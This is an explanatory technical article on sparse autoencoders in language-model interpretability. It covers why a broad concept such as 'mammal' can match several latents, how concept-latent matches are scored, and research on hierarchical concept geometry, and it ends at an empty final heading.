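# Why one concept can match several sparse autoencoder features

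## Sparse autoencoders, features and concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can recognise and name. Each part corresponds to one unit in the SAE's hidden layer, called a latent. Researchers label a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is active. If nearly all of these are passages about dogs, they call it the "dog" latent. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early large demonstration from the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to a one-layer language model.

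Ideally one concept would match one latent, but broad concepts often don't. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, covers a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. This sparse autoencoder has a latent for mammals, active on 0.027% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a sample of web text. It also has separate latents for dogs (0.026%), cats (0.015%), whales (0.016%) and dolphins (0.014%), a narrower one for pit bulls and a broader one for animals (0.029%). The percentages for dogs, cats and whales add up to 0.057%, more than twice the figure for mammals. Unless those three latents are very often active on the same tokens, the mammals latent must be inactive on many tokens about particular mammals.

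The labels are only rough guides because language models wrote them. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one latent from Google's Gemma 3, "information related to large animals, specifically mammals" and "defining concepts and their descriptions". The latent is active on 2.9% of tokens and most strongly promotes words such as "whose", "with" and "which", so the second label looks much more accurate.

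### Activation vectors and feature directions

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector x, for every token of its input. In GPT-2 Small, x has 768 entries, so we can picture it as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions.

Most work on sparse autoencoders starts from the linear representation hypothesis. A feature, in this usage, is a property that the network itself represents, and the hypothesis gives each feature a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then approximately a weighted sum:

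x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here v₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is how strongly that feature is present, which is zero on most inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can inspect the directions in toy models but have to estimate them in a trained network.

The hypothesis may hold only in part. *The world inside neural networks*, by the interpretability research company Goodfire, argues that networks often do not use clean linear directions. In its example, a model of a moving car, a straight path between the activations for two positions of the car passes through states that garble the model's output. This is hard to reconcile with a single straight "position" direction.

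Features, concepts and latents are different things. A concept is a property or category that people name, such as "mammal". A latent is something the sparse autoencoder has learned, and it may or may not correspond to a feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also distinguishes features from latents, though many papers call latents "SAE features".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder receives activation vectors without any labels. Its encoder first computes an activation aᵢ for each latent i:

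aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The vector wᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, and the dot product measures how far x, after subtraction of a shared offset b, extends along it. The bias cᵢ shifts the threshold. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the latent stays silent unless x reaches far enough in its direction. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents that are active:

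x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction. The m decoder directions together form the dictionary, and m is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

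‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the total activation multiplied by λ. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in many ways, and the penalty favours those with little total activation, which tend to use few latents. Training usually holds every decoder direction at length one, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

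The penalty sets weak activations to zero and slightly shrinks the rest. Suppose a feature is present with strength s, and one latent has exactly its direction and activation a. The loss is (s − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = s − λ/2, or at a = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 gets none.

Another common way to enforce sparsity is the TopK rule, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents alongside the L1 penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest scores, applies ReLU to them and sets all the others to zero, so even a latent with a positive score is set to zero if k others score higher. Training minimises the reconstruction error alone.

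The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. A lower L0 means a sparser code. TopK limits L0 to at most k, while under the L1 penalty it depends on λ. Neither training objective has a term for human concepts. If a "mammal" latent appears, it is because it helps to reconstruct activation vectors with few active latents.

### One unit with many concepts, one concept with many units

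Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This response to several unrelated concepts is called polysemanticity, and it is common. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%.

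Neurons can still be useful units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs on a standard test. On that test, circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder latents.

Whether several concepts count as unrelated also depends on the vocabulary. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Zhang and colleagues mention Nick Cammarata's alternative interpretation, that the neuron detects a single shape that cats and cars share and that has no everyday name. A unit can also match several concepts because they share an obvious attribute. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives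 the example of "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", which may all match one latent for yellow.

In a distributed representation, one concept involves several units. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains this with coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscience literature. In one code, each neuron stands for one coloured shape, such as a red circle or a red square. No neuron in this code is polysemantic, yet "red" is spread across all the neurons for red things, much as "mammal" might be spread across latents for dogs, cats and whales. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, could still read "red" from this code, but Olah does not think the code should count as having a "red" feature. In another code, which Olah calls composition, some neurons stand for colours and others for shapes, so "red" has its own neuron and a red circle is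 represented by two.

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in very small networks. A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, meaning that their dot product is not zero. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, the directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover the strength of each feature to a stated accuracy.

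One example represents three features as unit vectors in a plane, at 120° to each other, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the input's dot products with the three vectors are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features rarely occur together.

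Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, because a rotation can produce them too. For example, if two neurons represent the features "dog" and "HTTP request" with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). A text about dogs now raises both neurons, and an HTTP request lowers the first and raises the second, so both neurons depend on both features. But the two directions are still orthogonal, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Projecting an activation onto the "dog" direction therefore gives the strength of "dog" with no contribution from "HTTP request".

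Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

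### Parents, children and partial overlap

"Mammal" and "dog" form a hierarchy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call the broader concept the parent and the narrower one the child. The presence of the child typically implies the presence of the parent. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, so the child's set lies inside the parent's. A concept may have more than one parent, since a whale is both a mammal and a marine animal.

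The concepts "pet" and "mammal" overlap, but neither implies the other. A pet dog is both, but a pet goldfish is not a mammal and a wild whale is not a pet. Because the two concepts often occur together in text, a latent for pets could be active on many passages about mammals without being a parent or a child of "mammal".

Ideally, the latents for a hierarchy of concepts would be nested too, so that the parent latent is active whenever the child latent is. Zhang and colleagues found that this rarely happened in 36 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used clearly nested concepts, such as "begins with st" inside "begins with s", and matched each concept to the latent with the fewest active tokens among those covering at least 70% of the concept. Of 58,104 nested pairs of concepts, only 0.8% had latents nested in the same way. In 39% of the pairs, parent and child matched the same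 latent. Although these concepts concern spelling, the result suggests that the problem with "mammal" is not limited to animal concepts.

### An example with four directions

A small artificial example makes the explanations easier to compare. Let *mammal*, *dog*, *cat* and *whale* be orthogonal unit vectors in a four-dimensional space. A text about mammals in general produces *mammal*, and a text about a particular kind of mammal produces the sum of *mammal* and the vector for that kind.

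| Text about | Activation vector | Coordinates (mammal, dog, cat, whale) |
|---|---|---|
| mammals in general | *mammal* | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| dogs | *mammal* + *dog* | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| cats | *mammal* + *cat* | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| whales | *mammal* + *whale* | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

The table shows a hierarchy, since *dog* never occurs without *mammal* but *mammal* can occur without *dog*. There is no superposition, because the four features fit into four dimensions. Even so, the activation vectors for dog text and cat text are not orthogonal. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is ½. This similarity comes entirely from their shared parent feature, *mammal*.

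A dictionary that matched this model would have four latents, one for each direction. On dog text, the mammal and dog latents would each have an activation of 1, ignoring the slight shrinkage under an L1 penalty, and the other two would be inactive. If the four kinds of text were equally common, L0 would be (1 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.75. The mammal latent would be active on all four kinds, so a search for "mammal" would find one complete match.

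Four explanations could account for the more scattered matches in real dictionaries, and more than one may apply to the same concept:

1. The feature directions overlap, so that a latent for one feature also picks up part of another.
2. The dictionary has no latent for "mammal", or the list of labels has no word for the latent that is there.
3. Sparse training divides the broad concept, because one latent that covers both "dog" and "mammal" costs less than two separate ones (the source of what researchers call feature splitting and feature absorption).
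4. The model does not hold "mammal" as one unit at all, and the category exists only in the vocabulary of the people searching for it.

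## How a match between a concept and a latent is measured

Researchers usually test whether a latent matches a concept in one of four ways. They can compare the inputs that activate the latent with the inputs to which the concept applies, compare the latent's decoder direction with a direction for the concept, train a classifier on a few latents, or change the latent's activation and see how the model responds. These tests can give different results, and each needs a threshold, so the number of latents that match a concept such as "mammal" depends partly on the test and threshold used.

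A hypothetical test set has 1,000 texts, of which 100 are about dogs, 100 about cats, 100 about whales and 700 about things other than mammals. The dictionary has one latent that is active on exactly the dog texts, another on exactly the cat texts and a third on exactly the whale texts, but none that is active on all 300 mammal texts.

### Overlap of activations

The simplest test treats a latent as a yes-or-no classifier that answers "yes" whenever its activation is above zero. A true positive (TP) is an input where the latent is active and the concept applies. A false positive (FP) is one where the latent is active but the concept does not apply, and a false negative (FN) is one where the concept applies but the latent is silent. Three scores follow:

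precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As a classifier for "mammal", the dog latent has 100 true positives, no false positives and 200 false negatives. Its precision is 1, its recall is ⅓ and its F1 is 0.5. The cat and whale latents get the same scores. The union of the three is active whenever at least one of them is, so it covers all 300 mammal texts and has an F1 of 1. Their intersection is active only when all three are, which never happens, so its F1 is 0.

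| Rule for a match | Matches for "mammal" |
|---|---|
| One latent with precision of at least 0.9 | 3 |
| One latent with F1 of at least 0.4 | 3 |
| One latent with F1 of at least 0.6 | 0 |
| Union of up to three latents with F1 of at least 0.9 | 1 group of three |

Precision and recall are more informative separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, suggest that high precision with low recall may mean a unit is narrower than the concept, such as a unit for French nouns when the concept is French text. The dog latent fits this pattern. Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit is broader than the concept or polysemantic.

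The scores also depend on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a "politician" unit. If the negatives are all names of other people, a unit that responds to anything political passes the test. If the negatives are random tokens, a unit that responds to people in general passes. Likewise, if none of the 700 other texts in the invented set were about birds, fish or insects, a latent for animals would look like a perfect latent for mammals.

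### Similarity of directions

The second test compares the direction a latent adds to the reconstruction with a direction for the concept, regardless of when the latent is active. The concept's direction is often the weight vector of a linear probe. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

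In the four-direction example, a probe for "mammal" could have the direction (1, 0, 0, 0). A dog latent's decoder direction might be *dog*, with a cosine of 0 to the probe, or *mammal* + *dog* scaled to length one, with a cosine of 0.71. If both versions are active on the same dog texts, both have an F1 of 0.5 for "mammal". If the cat and whale latents also include *mammal*, three latents match at a cosine threshold of 0.7 and none match at 0.8.

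*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that, even if the reconstruction is exact, two latents can have identical decoder directions and an activation similarity of 0, or perpendicular directions and an activation similarity of 1. In practice, decoder similarity and activation similarity often agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the coefficient of determination between the two measures was 0.87, where 1 would mean that either one predicts the other perfectly.

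There are exceptions, though. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two latents from a small language model, Pythia-160M, that match by direction and effect but hardly match by activation. One is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations had a similar effect on its output. But in a sample where the latents were active 316 and 57 times, they were active together only 7 times.

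For image models, the concept's direction can come from text. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, maps images and captions into the same space, so a word also has a vector there. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) names each latent with the word from a large vocabulary whose vector is closest to the latent's decoder direction. Without a minimum cosine similarity, this rule names every latent, even when the closest word is a poor match.

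### Probing with the best k latents

A concept may be easy to read from a few latents together even if no single latent matches it. Gurnee and colleagues developed k-sparse probing to study this in neurons, and others now apply it to latents. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k units (neurons or latents). Trying every set of k units quickly becomes impractical, so researchers usually rank the units first, for example by the difference between their average activations with and without the concept. They then train a classifier on the k highest-ranked units.

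In the invented test set, the best probe for "mammal" has an F1 of 0.5 with one latent, 0.8 with two and 1 with three. A fourth latent adds nothing. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use such jumps to count the latents a concept has split into. If going from k to k + 1 latents raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of the split. In a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, they found that "starts with L" had split into one latent for the capital letter and another for the lower-case one.

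The threshold of 0.03 was reasonable for letters, but it would miss much of a concept made up of many small parts. Suppose "mammal" had 40 equally common kinds, each with its own perfect latent. With k latents, F1 would be 2k/(40 + k). The twelfth latent would raise F1 by 0.0302 and the thirteenth by only 0.0290, so the rule would stop after 12 of the 40 latents.

In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) uses a different stopping rule to find latents for objects in an image generator. The rule takes the smallest k, up to 64, at which the probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all latents. On the 1,000 texts, this rule selects all three mammal latents, because two give only 90% accuracy. But if the set had 20 texts about each kind of mammal and 940 others, a single latent would reach 96%, so the rule would select only one, even though the dictionary had not changed.

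In experiments with artificial data, Zhang and colleagues found that matching a concept can take several latents either because of the concept's geometry or because the dictionary is poorly aligned, so needing several latents does not by itself identify the cause. For one concept that a single latent could match perfectly, the best latent in one dictionary had an F1 of only 0.475, while three latents together reached 0.996.

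### Intervening on a latent

The other tests show whether a latent carries information about a concept, but the model may not use that information. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their proposed scale of evidence and require an intervention for claims near the top.

The most common intervention is ablation, which sets a latent's activation to zero. This subtracts the latent's contribution, aᵢdᵢ, from the activation vector. The researcher then runs the rest of the model and measures how its output changes, for example in the score of the correct answer relative to other answers. In the four-direction example, ablating a latent with the direction *dog* on a text about a dog leaves *mammal* in place. Ablating one with the direction *mammal* + *dog* removes both, so the model may no longer treat the dog as a mammal. The two latents could have the same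 F1 despite these different effects.

Chanin and colleagues found a case where ablation contradicts the other tests. One latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary had an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". On that word, ablating a latent for "short" itself had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling answer. This second latent's cosine with the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12, so a threshold of 0.2 would have excluded it. But it activated so strongly that it still added about as much of the probe's direction as the first latent usually did.

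Researchers can also add a latent's direction where the concept is absent. Baker tests the same latents both ways, removing an object from some generated images and inserting it into others. The final images matter because later layers can restore a concept that an edit removed from one layer.

### Matching a concept to one latent or to several

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compares one-to-one with many-to-one matching on concepts that people had labelled in images. The images come from two collections, one of bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as throat colour or bill shape, and one of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

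One-to-one matching gives each concept the latent with the highest F1. The many-to-one method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds a group of latents. It picks the latent that best fits the concept, removes from the target the inputs which that latent covers, and repeats with the inputs that remain. It stops at a maximum group size, usually three, or when another latent no longer improves the F1 of the union. For "mammal" in the invented set, it would pick all three latents and reach an F1 of 1.

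Many-to-one matching scored higher for all four types of sparse autoencoder. The gain came from choosing latents that complement each other. For one type trained on the everyday scenes, taking the ten latents with the highest individual F1 gave an average score of 0.08 with a dictionary of 256 latents and 0.16 with 2,048, while the step-by-step method scored 0.34 and 0.40. These scores are F1 minus the F1 of an untrained sparse autoencoder, since a larger dictionary produces more matches by chance. When the researchers allowed up to 20 latents per bird attribute, half of the attributes needed five or fewer. Even so, every type scored well below a linear probe trained on the image model's output, so some of the information about the concepts was not available from small groups of latents.

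The method combines latents by taking their union, which suits a category made up of kinds better than a concept that combines two properties. For example, the bird attribute "yellow head" may share its latent for yellow with "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" and need another latent for the rest of its meaning. Suppose that in 100 bird photographs a latent for yellow is active on 40, a latent for conspicuous heads is active on 50, and both are active on exactly the 20 birds with yellow heads. The yellow latent alone has an F1 of 0.67 for "yellow head". The union covers 70 photographs and has an F1 of only 0.44, while the intersection has an F1 of 1. A method limited to unions would match "yellow head" to the yellow latent alone, but a linear probe could find the full match by requiring both latents.

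A latent can also get a high F1 by responding to something that often appears with the concept. One latent matched to "sports ball" was most active on four images related to tennis, one of which showed no ball. To detect such cases, the researchers used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute or object, and kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 of everyday scenes. They checked whether the matched latents switched on or off with the change. For TopK sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's output for the bird photographs, the matching score rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, while the score on the edited pairs peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Many of the additional matches in the larger dictionaries therefore probably did not track the attribute itself.

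### One latent per concept and one concept per latent

The tests so far start from a single concept. Zhang and Wang instead set out what a whole dictionary should look like if its latents are to serve as "atomic interpretable units". They propose five criteria:

- each concept has only one latent;
- every concept has a latent (completeness);
- each latent stands for only one concept;
- no latent is unused;
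- few latents are active on any one input.

Whether a dictionary meets the first three conditions depends on the list of concepts. The dog, cat and whale latents satisfy them if the list contains only "dog", "cat" and "whale". If the list also contains "mammal", that concept has either no latent or three.

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a language model, so Zhang and Wang use indirect measures. They judge completeness by reconstruction error and look for duplicates among latents whose decoder directions have a cosine above 0.7. A dictionary can look complete and free of duplicates by these measures even if it has no latent for mammals in general. For example, three latents with the directions *mammal* + *dog*, *mammal* + *cat* and *mammal* + *whale* reconstruct the dog, cat and whale texts exactly, and the cosine between any two of them is only 0.5.

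To test whether a latent stands for one concept, researchers have a language model describe the latent from examples. A language model then uses the description to rank three new inputs by how strongly they activate the latent. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. Ranking the inputs avoids a weakness of yes-or-no tests on random text, where a rare latent may never be active. For example, the GPT-2 latent for mammals is active so rarely that most random samples of 1,000 tokens contain no positive example, and even a wrong description would look accurate.

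Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders this way. The quarter of latents that accounted for the largest share of total activation had 61.8% correct rankings, against 64.1% for the others. In the median dictionary, they also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. The gap in rankings is small and was not significant for two of the seven types of sparse autoencoder, but an average over all latents gives these influential ones no extra weight.

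Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested whether latents keep concepts apart better than neurons do. For each of four parts of speech, they took the 80 neurons of Gemma 2 2B with the highest average activation, then did the same with the latents of a sparse autoencoder that has roughly 16,000 of them. About 38% of the neurons were common to all four parts of speech, compared with about 18% of the latents. They also measured how much the activations of a neuron or latent differ between concepts, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution for every concept) to 1 (no overlap). On texts in 14 categories, the average was 0.405 for neurons, 0.621 for that sparse autoencoder and 0.680 for one with about 65,000 latents.

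These results are good evidence that latents are less polysemantic than neurons. Partially suppressing latents also removed concepts more selectively than partially suppressing neurons. But the results do not show that each concept has only one latent. If the categories were "mammal" and "bird", separate latents for dogs, cats and whales would all get the maximum separability score of 1. Splitting a category into more latents can therefore leave this score unchanged or even raise it.

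### Noise and validity of the scores

Researchers often use such scores to decide which sparse autoencoder is better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the main scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. It did not examine SAEBench's absorption score, which is meant to diagnose one specific failure.

The audit measured noise by running each test five times on the same sparse autoencoder with different random seeds. For the original SAEBench test with a single latent (k = 1), average accuracy was 0.722, and two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A newer version, with 113 datasets instead of 5, needed a difference of only 0.004. One intervention test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, removes the latents most important to a probe for one concept and checks whether probes for related concepts are affected less.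 With 50 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094, so a single run provides very little information.

Because a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin also trained 35 sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, some of them arranged as parents and children. Some test concepts were combinations of features, just as "the letter L" might be "capital L or lower-case l". Scores from k-sparse probing generally rose with the similarity between the learned decoder directions and the true ones. But a probe could be nearly perfect even when the dictionary was rather inaccurate. Single-feature probes using 16 latents had an accuracy above 0.99 in almost every trained dictionary, while the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

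The intervention tests did worse. When ten latents were removed, the Targeted Probe Perturbation score had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the directions. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a probe on data where two properties always occur together, then checks whether removing latents for one of them corrects the resulting bias. It ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell as sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B were trained further. Chanin recommends against using either test. These results do not invalidate ablating a single latent to answer a specific question, because both benchmarks also depend on probes and on the number of latents removed.

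Even the better tests often failed to distinguish similar sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one type of sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, each with three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. In the original SAEBench test, the variants' rankings with one latent and with ten latents had a correlation of −0.4, so variants that ranked higher when the test used one latent per concept tended to rank lower when it used ten.

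## First explanation: the feature directions overlap

A latent responds to any part of the activation vector that points partly along its encoder direction. If the directions for "mammal", "dog", "cat" and "whale" are not perpendicular, a text about one of them raises the scores of the latents for the others, and a search for "mammal" returns several latents. Superposition makes some overlap between directions unavoidable.

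How much the overlap matters depends on its cause. Crowding makes directions overlap because many of them have to fit into few dimensions. Vectors also overlap when they share a part. For example, the vectors for dog text and cat text both contain *mammal*. Shared content produces far larger cosine similarities than crowding does.

### Crowding

The cosine between two random directions in m dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so a typical cosine is 1/48, or about 0.02. Superposition does not force any pair of features to overlap much more than that. Shi and colleagues review the Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap among d directions in m dimensions. The limit is √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), which is also about 0.02 for a million features in 2,304 dimensions.

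Some pairs will overlap more than others by chance. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measures crowding by averaging each feature's largest overlap with any other feature. This average is about 0.15 in its artificial data, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The paper estimates that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need about a billion features to be equally crowded.

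Small overlaps can also add up. Suppose 100 unrelated features are present with strength 1, and each has a cosine of about 0.02 with *mammal*, positive or negative at random. Their contributions partly cancel, but the total is typically about 0.2 in size. When it is positive, it may be enough to activate a "mammal" latent on text unrelated to mammals.

Even so, crowding is a poor explanation for the matches that researchers find. If it were the main cause, the extra matches for "mammal" would be accidental, and a latent for HTTP requests would be as likely to match as one for dogs. A trained network may not place its directions at random, but if it places "dog" near "mammal" because the two are related, the overlap reflects what they have in common.

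### Shared content

In the four-direction example, the vector for dog text has a cosine of 0.71 with *mammal* and 0.5 with the vector for cat text. Even the smaller value is 24 times the typical cosine between random directions in Gemma 2 2B.

These values depend on how strong the specific part is. If *mammal* has strength 1 and each specific part has strength s, the cosine between child and parent is 1/√(1 + s²), and the cosine between two children is 1/(1 + s²).

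| Strength of the specific part (s) | Cosine of the dog vector with *mammal* | Cosine of the dog vector with the cat vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Suppose a dictionary has three latents whose encoder and decoder directions are the dog, cat and whale vectors, scaled to length one. A text about mammals in general gives each latent a score of 0.71. A text about dogs gives the dog latent 1.41 and the other two 0.71. If the latents switch on at 0.5, all three are active on every mammal text, so "mammal" has three complete matches. If they switch on at 1, each is active only on its own kind of mammal, so "mammal" has three partial matches, each with a cosine of 0.71 to the concept's direction. In both cases the overlap is large and the concept has several matches, which is the best argument for the first explanation.

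### Parents and children in the output layer

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that language models contain shared content of this kind. It examines the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation vector into probabilities for the next token. Every token has an output vector, and the larger the dot product of that vector with the activation vector, the more probable the token. The paper treats a concept as a set of tokens, and a child concept's set is contained in its parent's.

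Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by the effect of adding it to the activation vector. Adding the vector for "mammal" should make mammal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of different mammals. If it raised the probability of "dog" relative to "cat", it would be a mixture of "mammal" and "dog". They prove that the vector must then have the same dot product with every mammal word and, with a suitable choice of origin, a dot product of zero with every other word. This shared dot product determines the vector's length, which must be fixed before one concept's vector can be meaningfully subtracted from another's.

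Write **m** for the mammal vector and **d** for the dog vector. Adding **d** − **m** shifts probability from other mammals to dogs. If **m** were not perpendicular to this difference, adding **m** would also make dogs more or less likely relative to other mammals, which the definition forbids. So

**m** · (**d** − **m**) = 0

and the dog vector consists of the whole mammal vector plus a perpendicular part. The four-direction example has this structure, with **m** = *mammal* and **d** = *mammal* + *dog*. The equation also implies that the cosine between parent and child is the parent's length divided by the child's. The two vectors therefore overlap a lot unless the child's is much longer.

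Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They whitened the output vectors (subtracted the average vector and rescaled so that the vectors vary equally in all directions), then estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. Under the theory, words in the concept should score 1 and all others 0. The remaining 30% of the concept's words averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0.

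Adding vectors to the activations also had roughly the predicted effect. The vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs.

For most noun concepts, the cosine between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to 0. Chance doesn't explain this, even though random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If child and parent were unrelated vectors of equal length, this cosine would be −0.71. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosine was far from 0. Results for Meta's LLaMA 3 8B were similar.

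Park and colleagues expect the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" to be hard for a sparse autoencoder to disentangle because they are "strongly co-linear". A dictionary with one direction for "animal" and others for the differences, such as "mammal" minus "animal", would separate the three concepts cleanly.

### Objections to the hierarchical geometry

The essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening and high dimension produce these patterns almost everywhere. It applied the same code to emotions and to nonsense categories such as "toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus, submarine". The plots looked much like those for animals, as did plots made with random output vectors from an untrained model. Whitening makes the output vectors closer to perpendicular. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them exactly perpendicular,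 and the predicted relations would then hold for any invented hierarchy.

Park, the first author, replied that the emotion plot did not use an estimated vector for "joy". With one, the cosine between "sadness" and the difference between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.68, so the two were far from perpendicular. In a control in the revised paper, the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words. When they used all the words, the shuffled cosines were also near 0, because the child's words are also among the parent's. The researchers then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words, so that the child's sample no longer lay inside the parent's. The shuffled cosines moved to about −0.2, while the real ones stayed near 0. Dimension and set inclusion alone therefore do not explain the result for real words.

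This geometry may still come from something simpler than a mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. They built artificial word vectors from this pattern alone, letting co-occurrence fall exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. In these vectors, the child-minus-parent differences were again nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parents, even though the data had no noise. On this account, the similarity between "dog" and "cat" is real, but the model need not compute "mammal" separately and add it to both.

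It is also uncertain how far the result extends to the activations that sparse autoencoders usually decompose. Park and colleagues note that their whitening works only at the final layer. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that the method also covers only concepts whose members are single tokens, so it cannot handle "Babe Ruth" as a child of "baseball player". Without whitening, the differences were no longer perpendicular to the parents. This matters because a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is normally an ordinary squared distance between unwhitened vectors.

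### Conditional orthogonality and matching pursuit

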